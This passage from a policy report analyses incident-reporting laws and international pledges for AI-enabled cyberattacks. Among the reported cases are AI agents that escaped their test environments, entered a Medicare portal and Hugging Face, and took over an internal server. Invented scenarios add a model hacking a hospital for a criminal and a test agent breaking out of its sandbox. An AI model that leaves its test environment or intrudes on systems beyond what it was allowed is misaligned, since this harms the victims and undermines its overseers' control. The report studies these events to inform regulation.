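A draft bill by Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, comes closest to the state laws. It would reportedly give developers seven days to report an incident to the Commerce Department, which would then have 48 hours to inform Congress. New York and Illinois allow developers 72 hours, and California allows 15 days. If the seven days ran from discovery and the bill covered intrusions without injury, OpenAI would have had to report the Medicare break-in by August 19, 22 days before it emailed Services Australia, and the Commerce Department would have had to inform Congress by August 21. Neither deadline would have applied if the bill defined reportable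 incidents as narrowly as California does.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, proposed by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in September 2025, would require developers to put their most advanced models through a federal testing programme before releasing them, with fines of at least $1 million a day for violations. Unlike the October statement, the bill includes a penalty, but it applies mainly to releasing a model without taking part in the programme, and most of the 2026 intrusions happened during testing. Another bill, linked in Johnson's reporting on the guidance, would create a federal body to investigate hacks carried out by AI.

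Business groups have concentrated on voluntary sharing. Associations of infrastructure operators, citing threats from AI, asked Congress to renew the 2015 cybersecurity information-sharing law for ten years, Geller (2026) reported on November 3 in *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*. That law protects companies that choose to share information about threats but does not require them to report anything. Leiserson (2026) called for more leadership from Congress in *Upheaval, Action, Leadership*, his testimony to two House subcommittees about AI-enabled cyber incidents.

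### Would a federal law override the states?

Congress can pre-empt state law by passing a statute that displaces state rules on the same subject. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have banned enforcement of many state AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. That December, Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department team to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard that would displace conflicting state laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, and California's reporting duty took effect three weeks later.

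The effect of pre-emption on incident reporting would depend on what replaced the state duties. A ban on state AI laws with no federal replacement would remove the only reporting duty now in force for frontier developers in the United States. A federal statute that used the agencies' definition of a control incident would cover far more than the three state laws do, even if it overrode them all.

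A federal standard could also take effect in California without pre-emption, because the state lets developers follow a designated federal equivalent. Even a guidance document can qualify if its reporting standards are at least as strict as the state's. A developer that chooses the federal standard and fails to meet it violates California law. If Michael's process is strict enough to qualify, a developer that opted into it could face a state penalty for ignoring it, even though the process itself carries no penalty.

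## Do general cyber incident laws already cover AI-enabled attacks?

General cyber incident laws cover many serious AI-enabled attacks because they depend on what happened to a computer system, not on the attacker's tools. But they mostly place the duty to report on the victim or on the company whose software the attacker exploited. The AI model's developer usually has no duty to report, even if it has the best record of the attack.

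### An attack on a hospital

Suppose a criminal pays for access to a model that Halden, the invented developer, sells over the internet. He tells the model he is a consultant with permission to test the security of Eastmoor, a hospital. The model finds a previously unknown flaw in the hospital's remote-access software, writes code to exploit it and gets in on Monday night. It copies the records of 1.2 million patients. The criminal then encrypts the appointment system and demands a ransom.

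At 10:00 on Tuesday, Eastmoor's staff conclude that someone has broken in. On Thursday, a Halden employee follows up on an automatic alert, reads the whole exchange and bans the account.

The table puts the same attack under each of the main laws in turn.

| Law | Who reports | Trigger | Reporting clock | Recipient | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIRCIA (US), as proposed in 2024 | Eastmoor | A substantial cyber incident, or a ransom payment | 72 hours from reasonable belief; 24 hours from payment | CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency | Final rule went to the White House on October 1, 2026; still pending on November 10 |
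| SEC rule (US) | Eastmoor's owner, if its shares are publicly traded | An incident material to investors | Four business days from deciding that it is material | Investors, through a public filing | In force since December 2023 |
| NIS2 Directive (EU) | Eastmoor | An incident that causes, or could cause, severe disruption or considerable damage | 24 hours for an early warning, 72 hours for a fuller notice, then a final report within a month | The national cyber response team or regulator | National laws were due in October 2024; many countries were late |
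| GDPR (EU) | Eastmoor | A personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours from awareness | The data protection authority, and patients if the risk is high | In force since 2018 |
| Cyber Resilience Act (EU) | The maker of the remote-access software | An actively exploited flaw, or a severe incident affecting the product's security | 24 hours for an early warning, 72 hours for a fuller notice, then a final report | The national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | Reporting duty since September 11, 2026 |
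| Incident reporting measures (China) | Eastmoor | A "relatively major" incident or worse, such as a leak of over 1 million people's data | One hour for critical infrastructure, four hours for most others | The sector's regulator and the police, or the provincial internet regulator | In force since November 2025 |
| CERT-In directions (India) | Eastmoor, and arguably Halden | Any of about 20 listed types of incident, including unauthorised access | Six hours from noticing it or hearing of it | CERT-In, the national response team | In force since 2022 |

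If the deadlines ran from Tuesday at 10:00, Eastmoor would have to report by 14:00 that day in China (11:00 if it were critical infrastructure) and by 16:00 in India. The early warning under NIS2 would be due on Wednesday at 10:00. The fuller NIS2 notice, the GDPR notice and the CIRCIA report would be due on Friday at 10:00. If a listed owner decided on Wednesday that the attack was material, it would have until the following Tuesday to file. Halden reads its log on Thursday, too late to help with the earliest reports but in time for the more detailed ones.

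### The American rules

Congress passed CIRCIA, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, in 2022 and left the details to CISA. *CIRCIA* (Jaikaran, 2024), a Congressional Research Service briefing, describes the rule CISA proposed. An incident would be "substantial" if it caused a serious loss of security in the victim's systems, seriously affected the safety of industrial equipment, stopped the victim doing business, or exposed its data through a supplier. CISA expected the rule to cover more than 300,000 organisations and cost about $2.6 billion over 11 years. If an organisation failed to report, CISA could ask it for information, then issue a subpoena, then refer the case to the Justice Department.

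CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for the final rule. *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, by the law firm Wiley, notes that the draft now under review is not public, so nobody outside government knows how far CISA has changed the triggers or the list of organisations covered. Part of the difficulty is that the rule overlaps with existing federal requirements to report cyber incidents. Jaikaran writes that a federal council found more than 50 of them. Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026) quotes Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as saying "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the new rule around them.

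Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA, as Mascellino notes. An American hospital would still have to tell its patients and the federal health department about the stolen records, but health privacy law allows up to 60 days.

CIRCIA might eventually cover AI developers too. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes a proposal to give AI that status, with CISA as the lead agency. The designation could help with thefts of model weights, because developers would then report attacks on their own systems. It would not make Halden report the attack on Eastmoor, because CIRCIA requires organisations to report only the incidents they suffer themselves.

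The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator, has a rule with a similar limit. A listed company must describe a material incident's nature, scope, timing and likely effect on the business, according to Merken and Scarcella. But the SEC's definition covers only incidents that endanger the company's own systems or the information in them. If Halden were listed, a customer's attack on a hospital would not meet that definition, though Halden might have to tell investors for another reason, such as a large lawsuit.

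### Europe, China and India

In the EU, Eastmoor would probably report the break-in to the cyber authorities under NIS2, because its services failed, and again to the data protection authority under the GDPR, because it lost patient records. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed creating a single portal for such reports and extending the GDPR deadline from 72 hours to 96.

The Cyber Resilience Act requires the maker of the remote-access software, rather than the victim, to report the flaw once it learns that an attacker is exploiting it. But here the maker may not know. Halden has the flaw and the working exploit code in its log, but the Act does not require Halden to tell the maker. The Act covers products that companies place on the market, and a model that customers use only over the internet mostly falls outside it.

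China has the shortest reporting deadlines. Its measures require reports from network operators and grade incidents by their effects, such as the number of people whose data leaked or the financial loss. An operator that had reasonable protections, reported on time and limited the damage may receive a lighter penalty or none.

India's directions are the most likely to apply to a developer. They require any service provider, company or government body to report a listed incident within six hours of noticing it or hearing of it, and the wording does not limit this duty to victims. Read literally, they would require Halden to report by Thursday evening, at least if it did business in India. The list includes attacks on AI systems but has no category for attacks that use AI, so a report would not necessarily mention Halden's model.

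### What the hospital knows and what the developer knows

Eastmoor knows which systems failed and which patients it had to turn away, and with some work it can learn which files left its network. It may find the address of the last computer the attacker used, probably a rented server. It does not know who rented the server, how the attacker found the flaw or whether he has attacked other hospitals.

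Halden has a timestamped record of the criminal's instructions. It can see the false story about a security test, the search for weaknesses, each failed attempt and the code that worked. It also has his payment details and login addresses, though these may be stolen or disguised. If he tried the same method on three other hospitals, Halden can warn them before he gets in. But it may not know that he encrypted the appointment system, because he used another tool for that, and it cannot see whether a patient was harmed.

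If only Eastmoor reports, the authority therefore learns about the damage but little about how the attack was carried out. The cyber laws leave Halden out because their drafters wanted to know which essential services had failed and whose data had leaked, and the victim is the obvious party to ask. Before AI agents, the maker of an attacker's tools seldom had a record of the attack as it happened.

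In the EU, the Digital Services Act might apply. It requires hosting services, which store information for their customers, to alert the police promptly if they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. An attack that shuts down part of a hospital could meet that test. It is less clear whether a company that sells access to a model is a hosting service, although Halden does store its customers' conversations.

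### Why a victim often cannot tell that AI was used

A hospital's computers receive the same kinds of login attempts and commands whether a person, a simple program or an AI model generates them. The model runs on Halden's machines, but the attacker's software relays its commands, so the hospital may receive nothing that identifies Halden. An attack's speed is a clue that a model was involved, but attackers have used fast automatic scanners for decades, and a well-written phishing email doesn't prove that a model wrote it.

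Attackers sometimes leave better evidence that they used AI. Malware that sends requests to a model, like the HONESTCUE samples that Google found, contains the instructions for doing so. Hugging Face worked out that an autonomous agent had attacked it, but not whose model the agent used, and few hospitals could work out even that much. A rule requiring agents to identify themselves would help mainly with law-abiding operators, since criminals would try to remove the label.

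The reporting forms do little to prompt victims to share what they do know about an attacker's use of AI. CISA released a new version of its form on November 9, 2026. It covers malware, attempts to trick people, hacking techniques and insider threats, and takes about 30 minutes to prepare and complete (Pogorelec, 2026, *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked*). Neither Pogorelec nor Mascellino mentions a question about AI. Jaikaran's list of what a CIRCIA report would contain has no item on AI, and neither do the lists in NIS2 and the GDPR.

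A victim could still volunteer the information. The new form uses terms from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, which has an entry for obtaining AI tools. But someone filling in a form during an emergency is unlikely to look for that entry.

### When the developer's own agent is the intruder

Now suppose the intruder is an agent that Halden is testing, with no criminal involved. The agent leaves its test environment, enters Eastmoor's systems through the same flaw, copies some patient records and stops without encrypting anything. Eastmoor doesn't notice the intrusion. Halden finds it eight weeks later while reviewing old test runs.

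Eastmoor's duties hardly change, because they depend mainly on how the intrusion affects its systems and patients. CISA's proposal exempts approved security testing, but Eastmoor did not approve any. Eastmoor does not yet know about the intrusion, so its reporting clocks will not start until Halden tells it. Halden's email could give the hospital 72 hours to notify the data protection authority, but the same laws set no deadline for Halden to send that email. Services Australia was in a similar position until OpenAI emailed it about the Medicare portal.

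Some of the definitions also assume a human attacker. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a flaw is "actively exploited" if there is reliable evidence that a "malicious actor" has used it without the system owner's permission. Halden's agent had no permission, but it is debatable whether an agent that nobody told to attack is a malicious actor. If the agent is not one, the software's maker could argue that it need not report a flaw that an AI agent has already used to break into a hospital.

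A developer can also be a victim of its own agents, as OpenAI was when its agents took over an internal server. If this happened at a listed company, it could count as an incident on the company's own systems under the SEC rule. But the company would have to disclose it only if it was material to investors, and the hijacking of a few test servers probably would not be.

State officials have turned to more general laws. Dempsey reports in *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response* that 15 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI on August 3, 2026, asking it to preserve its records about Hugging Face. They thought OpenAI might have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws. Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena on August 20, and California's issued one on September 30. These powers can uncover a lot of evidence, but officials used them only after the attack became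 public.

### The November 2026 discussion and the 2015 law

Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026) reports that on November 12, 2026, the White House's AI task force discussed how to encourage critical infrastructure providers, including banks, energy firms and emergency services, to report attacks and weaknesses without fear of legal consequences. Emil Michael, the task force's vice chair, also described progress on national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents. The meeting produced no new rule or legal protection, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026).

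CISA, which would receive the reports under CIRCIA, is not on the White House's AI task force. Experts told Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, that without CISA the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators.

CIRCIA already contains much of the protection the task force discussed. According to Jaikaran, regulators could not use a CIRCIA report against the company that filed it, litigants could not obtain it for a trial, and nobody could sue over the report itself. A regulator could still act on the same facts if it learned them from another source, such as a journalist. Finishing the CIRCIA rule might therefore do more to reassure a nervous bank than creating a new scheme would.

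Companies that share threat information voluntarily rely on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. It lets them exchange "cyber threat indicators", such as an attacker's network addresses and methods, with one another and with the government, and protects them from liability for specified kinds of monitoring and sharing. Without the act, some defensive monitoring might break wiretapping or surveillance rules, according to Reuters.

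The Act lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025. The latest extension became law on September 2, 2026, and the Act will expire on December 11, 2026, unless Congress renews it, as business groups have requested.

The 2015 Act would help Halden warn Eastmoor and other hospitals about the criminal's methods, but would not require it to do so. If Halden's own agent were the intruder, the Act would protect Halden for sharing the agent's methods as threat indicators but not for the break-in itself, so Eastmoor could still sue over the stolen records. A company in that position has more to lose by speaking up than an ordinary victim does, and the Act does little to change that.

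### Adding an AI question to existing forms

The least burdensome remedy is to add a question to existing forms asking whether the victim suspects that the attacker used AI, and why. No one new would have to report, and the answers would cover attacks that no developer can see. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes a national system for tracking breaches and spotting similar attacks, with CISA leading its design. A question about AI would fit well in that system.

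The answers would be poor evidence of how common AI-enabled attacks are, because many victims would have to write "unknown" and others might blame AI to make a break-in sound harder to prevent. A better form would collect clues, such as the exact times of the attacker's commands, any text that looks like instructions to a model, and copies of the malware. CISA could then ask developers whether their logs matched these clues. But developers can currently decline to answer unless compelled by a subpoena or court order.

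### Obliging developers to report serious misuse

The alternative is to make Halden report once it discovers the attack. The authority would get information that Eastmoor cannot supply and could warn the criminal's other targets. The main objections concern privacy and the difficulty of judging what a customer intended.

People share medical questions, legal problems and company secrets with models. A broad duty to report suspicious conversations could send many of these to the government, and honest security researchers might stop using hosted models. American law also restricts what some online services may voluntarily tell the government about customers' messages, with an exception for emergencies that endanger life. It is unclear how far these restrictions apply to conversations with a model, so a careful developer may hesitate to report even when it wants to.

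American law on child sexual abuse material suggests a compromise. Online services must report such material when they become aware of it, but they do not have to search for it. This limits surveillance and avoids a constitutional problem, since a court might treat a company that searched on the government's orders as an agent of the state, which normally needs a warrant. But a developer could reduce its reports by monitoring less. A duty to report misuse could also be limited to the commands, addresses and targets involved in the attack. The 2015 law already takes this approach, requiring companies to remove personal information they know is not directly related to the threat before they share information about it.

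Intent is harder to determine, because a hired security tester and a criminal may ask a model for exactly the same things. The difference is whether the hospital gave permission, and the log contains only the customer's claim that it did. The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign told Claude that the work was defensive testing. A careful attacker can also split the work among several accounts so that no single conversation looks serious.

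An automatic alert should not be enough to require a report, because when serious attacks are rare, even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alerts. Suppose, for illustration, that customers hold 10 million conversations about computer security with a model each month, and 1,000 of them are part of a serious attack. A detector that catches 95 percent of the attacks and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest will flag 950 real attacks and 99,990 innocent conversations, so fewer than 1 in 100 alerts will be correct. An agency that received all of these alerts would learn very little, and the reports would seriously intrude on customers' privacy.

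A human should therefore review the case before it is reported. The reviewer can also ask Eastmoor whether it ordered a test. A hospital can usually answer within the hour, and the call would also warn it of a possible attack. This does not work if the log does not identify the target, or if the person who answers is the criminal's accomplice, but those cases are probably a minority.

A reporting duty on developers would also miss attackers who run open-weight models, which anyone can download, on their own computers. CSIS notes that such models have no safeguards or ones that are easy to remove. Some criminals would presumably switch to them if hosted services had to report misuse. As of December 2026, these models are some months behind the best hosted ones, so attackers who switched would lose some capability but could still carry out attacks.

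A narrow duty on developers is still the better remedy, because it would produce evidence that no victim has. It would apply when someone at the company has concluded that a customer used its model to break into an identifiable organisation. Halden reached that point on Thursday, when its employee read the log and banned the account. It had already done most of the work a report would take, and if it had called Eastmoor that afternoon, the hospital would have known which flaw to close.

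## How does an international promise become a binding reporting rule?

National reporting laws do little for victims abroad. When an agent from OpenAI, a California company, broke into a portal in Australia, no treaty required anyone in the United States to warn the Australian government. Governments and companies have made several joint pledges about AI since 2019, and the recent ones mention incidents, but courts cannot enforce these pledges.

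### The promises before Paris

| Promise | Words on incidents | Who made it | Notable absences |
|---|---|---|---|
| G20 AI Principles, June 2019 | None | G20 leaders, including those of the US and China | None among the G20 |
| Hiroshima code of conduct, October 2023 | "Work towards responsible information sharing and reporting of incidents" | The G7 countries and the EU | China, India |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, May 2024 | "Work toward information sharing" | 16 companies at first, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and China's Zhipu AI | DeepSeek |
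| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September 2026 | "Shared reporting of serious safety incidents" | Leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission | US, China, UK, France, Japan, India |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | "Recognize the value of strengthening existing reporting arrangements" | Nine states and nine companies | US, China, Google, Meta |

The G20 text has the broadest political support but provides the weakest basis for a binding reporting rule. In it, leaders only welcomed a set of "non-binding" principles, taken from the OECD, on subjects such as transparency and accountability.

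In the Hiroshima code, adopted under Japan's presidency, the G7 asks companies only to "work towards" reporting incidents. In February 2025 the OECD launched a reporting framework for the code, and 13 companies, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, agreed to take part in the first round. The framework is a questionnaire about a company's general practices, so a developer could answer every question without disclosing a specific incident, even if its agent had broken into a government system the week before.

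That month, the OECD separately published a common framework for describing AI incidents. It lists 29 items of information, seven of them essential. Nobody signed the framework, since it is a technical proposal, but it could be more useful to lawmakers than most of the promises because countries that used it could compare their reports. The OECD's definition of an incident requires harm, but the OECD also has a term, "AI hazard", for an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. A government that wanted reports of near misses could use that term.

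At Seoul, companies and governments made separate promises, none of which required a company to report incidents. The companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks, and their promise about information sharing was one item in a list of good practices. The UK government's announcement *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* names 27 countries, including the United States but not China, and the EU as signatories of a ministerial statement. Ten countries and the EU also endorsed the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), in which they "affirm the importance of international coordination and collaboration".

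The Call for Control came two months after the Hugging Face attack and refers to AI systems "gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems". *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) gives the text and lists the signatories as of September 21, including the leaders of Australia, Canada, Germany, Singapore and South Africa. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counted 21 countries, one more than the Finnish list.

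In this text, the leaders "call for" governments to coordinate standards and strengthen transparency, including through shared incident reporting. Most of the signatories run governments, so they are largely calling on themselves, but they chose not to write "we will".

### The Paris Call

President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted about 50 political leaders, executives and researchers on November 9, 2026, some in Paris and others by video. The meeting produced a declaration with three "strategic commitments" on evaluating models, responsibility, and sharing information about incidents. Macron wrote on X that he had obtained commitments from everyone on three priorities, including better sharing of alerts after a serious incident.

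Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) states that the governments, companies and researchers involved "are committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems". The commitment is firm, but what it covers is vague. The next paragraph is more specific, mentioning a shared classification of incidents and timely information on "serious cyber and AI control incidents". But there the signatories only "recognize the value" of strengthening existing arrangements and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". A government could plausibly claim to have kept its promise by holding one meeting on the subject.

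The same part of the declaration contains a firm promise to whistleblowers. Policy makers "commit to offer secure and confidential channels" for them, and an outsider can check whether a country has such a channel. Developers commit to disclose "model capabilities, limitations, and known risks" and to have ways of shutting their models down, but the list doesn't include incidents. A developer whose agents keep escaping from tests arguably has a known risk to disclose, but it could satisfy the promise with a general sentence about escapes, without identifying any victims.

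The text of the Paris call for AI safety and security and its list of signatories both changed within a day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six states, ten companies and four civil society groups, and notes that the statement "is being updated". In this version, the signatories call for urgent results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The French presidency's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch version add "verification" to these three areas.

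The latest official list, which the Dutch government published on November 10, names nine states and nine companies. The states are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK are new, and the Japanese developer Sakana AI, which was on the Canadian list, is no longer listed.

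Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting, although the US did not sign. China, Google and Meta did not sign either. Australia, Germany and the European Commission backed the Call for Control in September but are not on the Paris list. Only five states are on both lists: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway.

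### Turning the third commitment into a duty

To make a pledge like this binding, governments have to agree what counts as an incident, decide who reports to whom, set a reporting deadline, find a legal basis, penalize noncompliance, and arrange to share reports with one another. The Paris signatories left all of this open. The draft clauses below are one way to settle these questions, and each involves a choice that some people will object to.

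The declaration refers to serious cyber incidents, AI control incidents and "other material precursor signals of serious harm" without defining them. A draft could borrow from the guidance that three US agencies published in October 2026:

An incident is reportable if an AI agent takes a significant action that nobody told it to take and that breaks the limits its operator set, or if a person uses an AI model to do a substantial part of a cyberattack. Near misses of either kind are also reportable.

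Governments would have to decide whether the reporting rule applies to their own operations. An intelligence agency that used a model to break into a foreign network would be carrying out a reportable cyberattack. States would almost certainly exempt such operations. A government could then hide an embarrassing accident by labelling it an exempt operation, and other governments would have no way to check.

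The next gap is who reports, and to whom. The signatories mention sharing "between companies and government, between governments or between AI companies", which covers every possibility and requires none. The obvious rule would be for a company to report to its home government. But only three of the nine companies on the list have their head offices in a signatory state: Cohere in Canada, Mistral in France and Synthesia in the UK. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Hugging Face are American. A home-government rule would therefore miss the developers behind most of the known incidents of 2026, and the signatories would need something like this:

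> The company that trained the model must report to the signatory state where the affected computer system is. If no such system is in a signatory state, the company must report to the signatory state where it has its largest office.

An American company would be telling a foreign government about a weakness in its own systems, possibly before it told the US government. The US did not sign the declaration and might object.

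For the reporting clock, the declaration offers only the word "timely". The existing deadlines range from 72 hours in New York and Illinois, through five days for a serious breach under the EU's Code of Practice, to 15 days in California. A draft could take the shortest of these:

> The company must report within 72 hours of reasonably believing that an incident has happened. A state that receives a report must inform any other affected state within 24 hours.

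A long deadline delays word to the victim, but with a short one the first report will often be wrong in places, and governments would have to accept corrections without treating them as admissions.

The invented case of Halden and Brightwater shows how the choice of recipient affects when the affected country learns of an incident. Suppose Halden is in Canada and Brightwater is in Norway. Halden's agent deleted Brightwater's 400 orders on Friday at 22:00, and on Monday at 16:00 Halden reasonably believes that its agent was responsible. Under the draft, the Norwegian authority has the report by Thursday at 16:00. If Halden reported to Canada instead, and Canada then had 24 hours to tell Norway, the Norwegian authority might not hear until Friday at 16:00, almost a week after the deletion.

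Next comes the legal basis:

> Each signatory must give these rules the force of law by December 31, 2027.

The signatories differ most in their power to make the promise binding. The UK and Canada can ask their parliaments for a statute. Finland, France and the Netherlands would have to work through the EU, because the AI Act gives the European Commission exclusive power to supervise general-purpose models. The gap in reporting intrusions that cause no injury would remain unless the EU amended the Act. Bahrain and Sierra Leone can pass their own laws, but a large developer might leave a small market rather than accept new obligations there.

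A penalty could be as simple as this:

> The authority may demand a company's records, and may fine a company that knowingly fails to report.

If each state sets its own fine, a developer has a reason to put its largest office in the most lenient state. A common minimum fine would prevent that, but governments guard their control over penalties, and agreeing on the amount could take longer than agreeing on everything else.

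Finally, states have to exchange what they receive. The signatories promised only to explore whether a mechanism would help. A draft might read:

> Each signatory must keep a contact point open day and night, and must keep confidential any report it receives from another signatory.

Governments would have to decide which fellow signatories to trust. The UK has already made such a choice in a bill now before Parliament. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes plans to restrict international information sharing to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. If that limit applied to AI incident reports, the UK could share them with five of the other eight Paris signatories, but not with Bahrain, Japan or Sierra Leone.

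The Medicare case roughly shows what the finished rules might achieve. OpenAI's security team had documented the intrusion by August 12, 2026. Australia is not a signatory, so OpenAI would have reported to the signatory state where it has its largest office. If that state is the UK, the British authority would have had the report by August 15. Australia would have had it by August 16 if the UK extended its 24-hour duty to countries outside the agreement. OpenAI's actual email arrived 25 days after that, on September 10.

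The declaration's second commitment may offer a shorter route to a reporting duty. The signatories commit to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards established or recognized by competent national authorities". If a national authority issued a standard that included incident reporting, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft would already have promised to follow it. The promise would still be unenforceable, but the companies would find it awkward to lobby against the standard. The second commitment therefore seems more useful than the third, even though the third covers incidents.

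### Chernobyl and SARS

States have twice written binding rules for telling one another about dangerous events, each time after one of them had kept quiet.

The reactor at Chernobyl exploded on April 26, 1986. The Soviet Union said nothing publicly until the evening of April 28, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident opened for signature five months later, on September 26, and entered into force on October 27.

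The convention has most of the elements that the Paris Call lacks. An accident triggers the duty to notify if it releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that may cross a border in amounts significant for another country's safety. The state where the accident happens must notify the countries that may be affected "forthwith", directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and give the time, place and nature of the accident. Each state must name a contact point. States may choose whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons, and governments would want much the same exemption for their own AI operations.

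The negotiators reached agreement before there was an international scale for rating the severity of nuclear events, which came only in 1990. This is somewhat encouraging for AI, where the US agencies have also put off a severity scale.

But the convention has no penalty for failing to report an accident. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. French analysts traced it to a region between the Volga and the Urals, but Russia denied that there had been an accident, and no state accepted responsibility. The levels in Europe were harmless, so the convention may not have required a notice. The case still shows how little other countries can do when the country that is the likely source denies an accident.

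The International Health Regulations took much longer. Member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) asked for a revision of the old rules in 1995, and the SARS epidemic of 2002–03, which China was slow to disclose, made the revision urgent. Members adopted the new regulations in May 2005. The regulations took effect in June 2007 and bind 196 parties.

Their trigger is cleverer than the nuclear one. A few diseases, such as smallpox, are always notifiable. For anything else, a health ministry asks four questions:

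- Is the public health impact serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions?

If the answer to any two of the four questions is yes, the state must notify the WHO within 24 hours of making the assessment. An event can therefore qualify before anyone knows how much harm it will do. A similar test could work for AI. The Medicare intrusion did little measurable damage, but it was unusual, and the same developer's agents had entered systems in other countries. It would probably have been reportable under such a test, but it would not have met California's definition.

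The regulations also let the WHO act when a government has not reported an event. It may use unofficial sources, such as news articles, and ask the government to verify them. The government must give at least an initial reply within 24 hours. On December 31, 2019, the WHO found a public notice from Wuhan's health authority about cases of pneumonia. It asked China for information on January 1 and got an answer on January 3. The reply was late, and the WHO could not impose a penalty, but it had learned of the outbreak and asked China about it without waiting for Beijing to report it.

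An AI treaty would be harder to make effective than the nuclear or health rules. Neighbouring countries can detect radiation or disease that crosses their borders, so a government that conceals an accident or an outbreak is likely to be found out. An AI agent's intrusion may leave evidence only in a private company's logs, as in the Medicare case, so even the company's own government may not know about it. The nuclear and health rules could also place the duty to report on states because states usually control or inspect the reactors and hospitals. An AI treaty would achieve little until each government had a national law requiring companies to report to it.

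### Treaty, statute, code or contract

| Route | Whom it binds | What it does well | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | States that join | Obliges governments to warn one another | Usually reaches companies only through national law |
| National statute | Companies within the state's jurisdiction | Allows courts and regulators to punish silence | Hard to enforce against a company with no local presence |
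| Code backed by a statute | Companies that the statute covers | Officials can update the details quickly | Cannot add duties that the statute lacks |
| Licence or procurement terms | Licence holders and government suppliers | The government can suspend the licence or cancel the contract | Does not reach companies that need neither |

The Chernobyl convention shows that states can agree on a treaty quickly, but the circumstances were exceptional because the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted one and nobody had to regulate a private industry first. Neither the United States nor China has signed even the Paris Call. An AI treaty without them could still oblige its members to warn one another about what they learn, but it could not make the US government pass on a report about OpenAI.

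The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. It provides for governments to manage the risks of AI to human rights and democracy and to exchange relevant information, but it has no procedure or deadline for notifying incidents.

Domestic statutes have done the most so far to make reporting binding. California's bill became a law in force in about a year, and New York and Illinois then adopted the same definition of a critical safety incident. This resembles international coordination on a small scale, since three legislatures made their laws compatible without a treaty. Copying is also risky, because hardly any real incident has met the definition they share.

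A national law can impose duties on foreign AI developers that have customers or offices in the country. The EU regulates American companies in this way. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the UK House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, observes that most developers of the most advanced models have their headquarters in the United States and China, beyond the UK's jurisdiction. But the larger ones sell to British customers and have British offices, so a UK law could still apply to them. Jurisdiction is a much stronger objection to national laws when a company publishes an open-weight model and has no staff or customers in the country.

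A code backed by a statute suits details that change quickly, such as the contents of a report. The EU's Code of Practice is the main example. However, a code cannot add to the harms that the statute lists, as the EU code's deadline for cybersecurity breaches shows.

Contracts are the fastest route. A government that buys access to a model can require the supplier to report any intrusion by its agents within 72 hours, whether or not the agents were working for that government. This takes no new law and no agreement from anyone but the supplier. However, if the supplier fails to report, the government can usually do no more than cancel the contract or claim damages, and the clause does not bind developers that sell it nothing. A licensing requirement would be stronger, because a developer without a licence could not operate, but it would first need a statute much more ambitious than a reporting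 law.

The routes work better together. A national statute should come first because it produces the reports that countries would exchange, and because a treaty takes the longest to put in place. A treaty can follow once a few countries have compatible laws, and contracts can cover some of the time in between.

### How far five countries have gone

| Country | Call for Control | Paris Call | Closest measure to a developer's reporting duty |
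|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Not on the list | Not on the list | AI Basic Act: a risk management system for safety incidents |
| Japan | Not on the list | Signed | AI Promotion Act: cooperation with government, without penalties |
| Canada | Signed | Signed | A 2022 bill that lapsed in January 2025 |
| Australia | Signed | Not on the list | Cyber laws that oblige victims to report |
| United Kingdom | Not on the list | Signed | Amendment to a cyber bill, tabled October 2026 |

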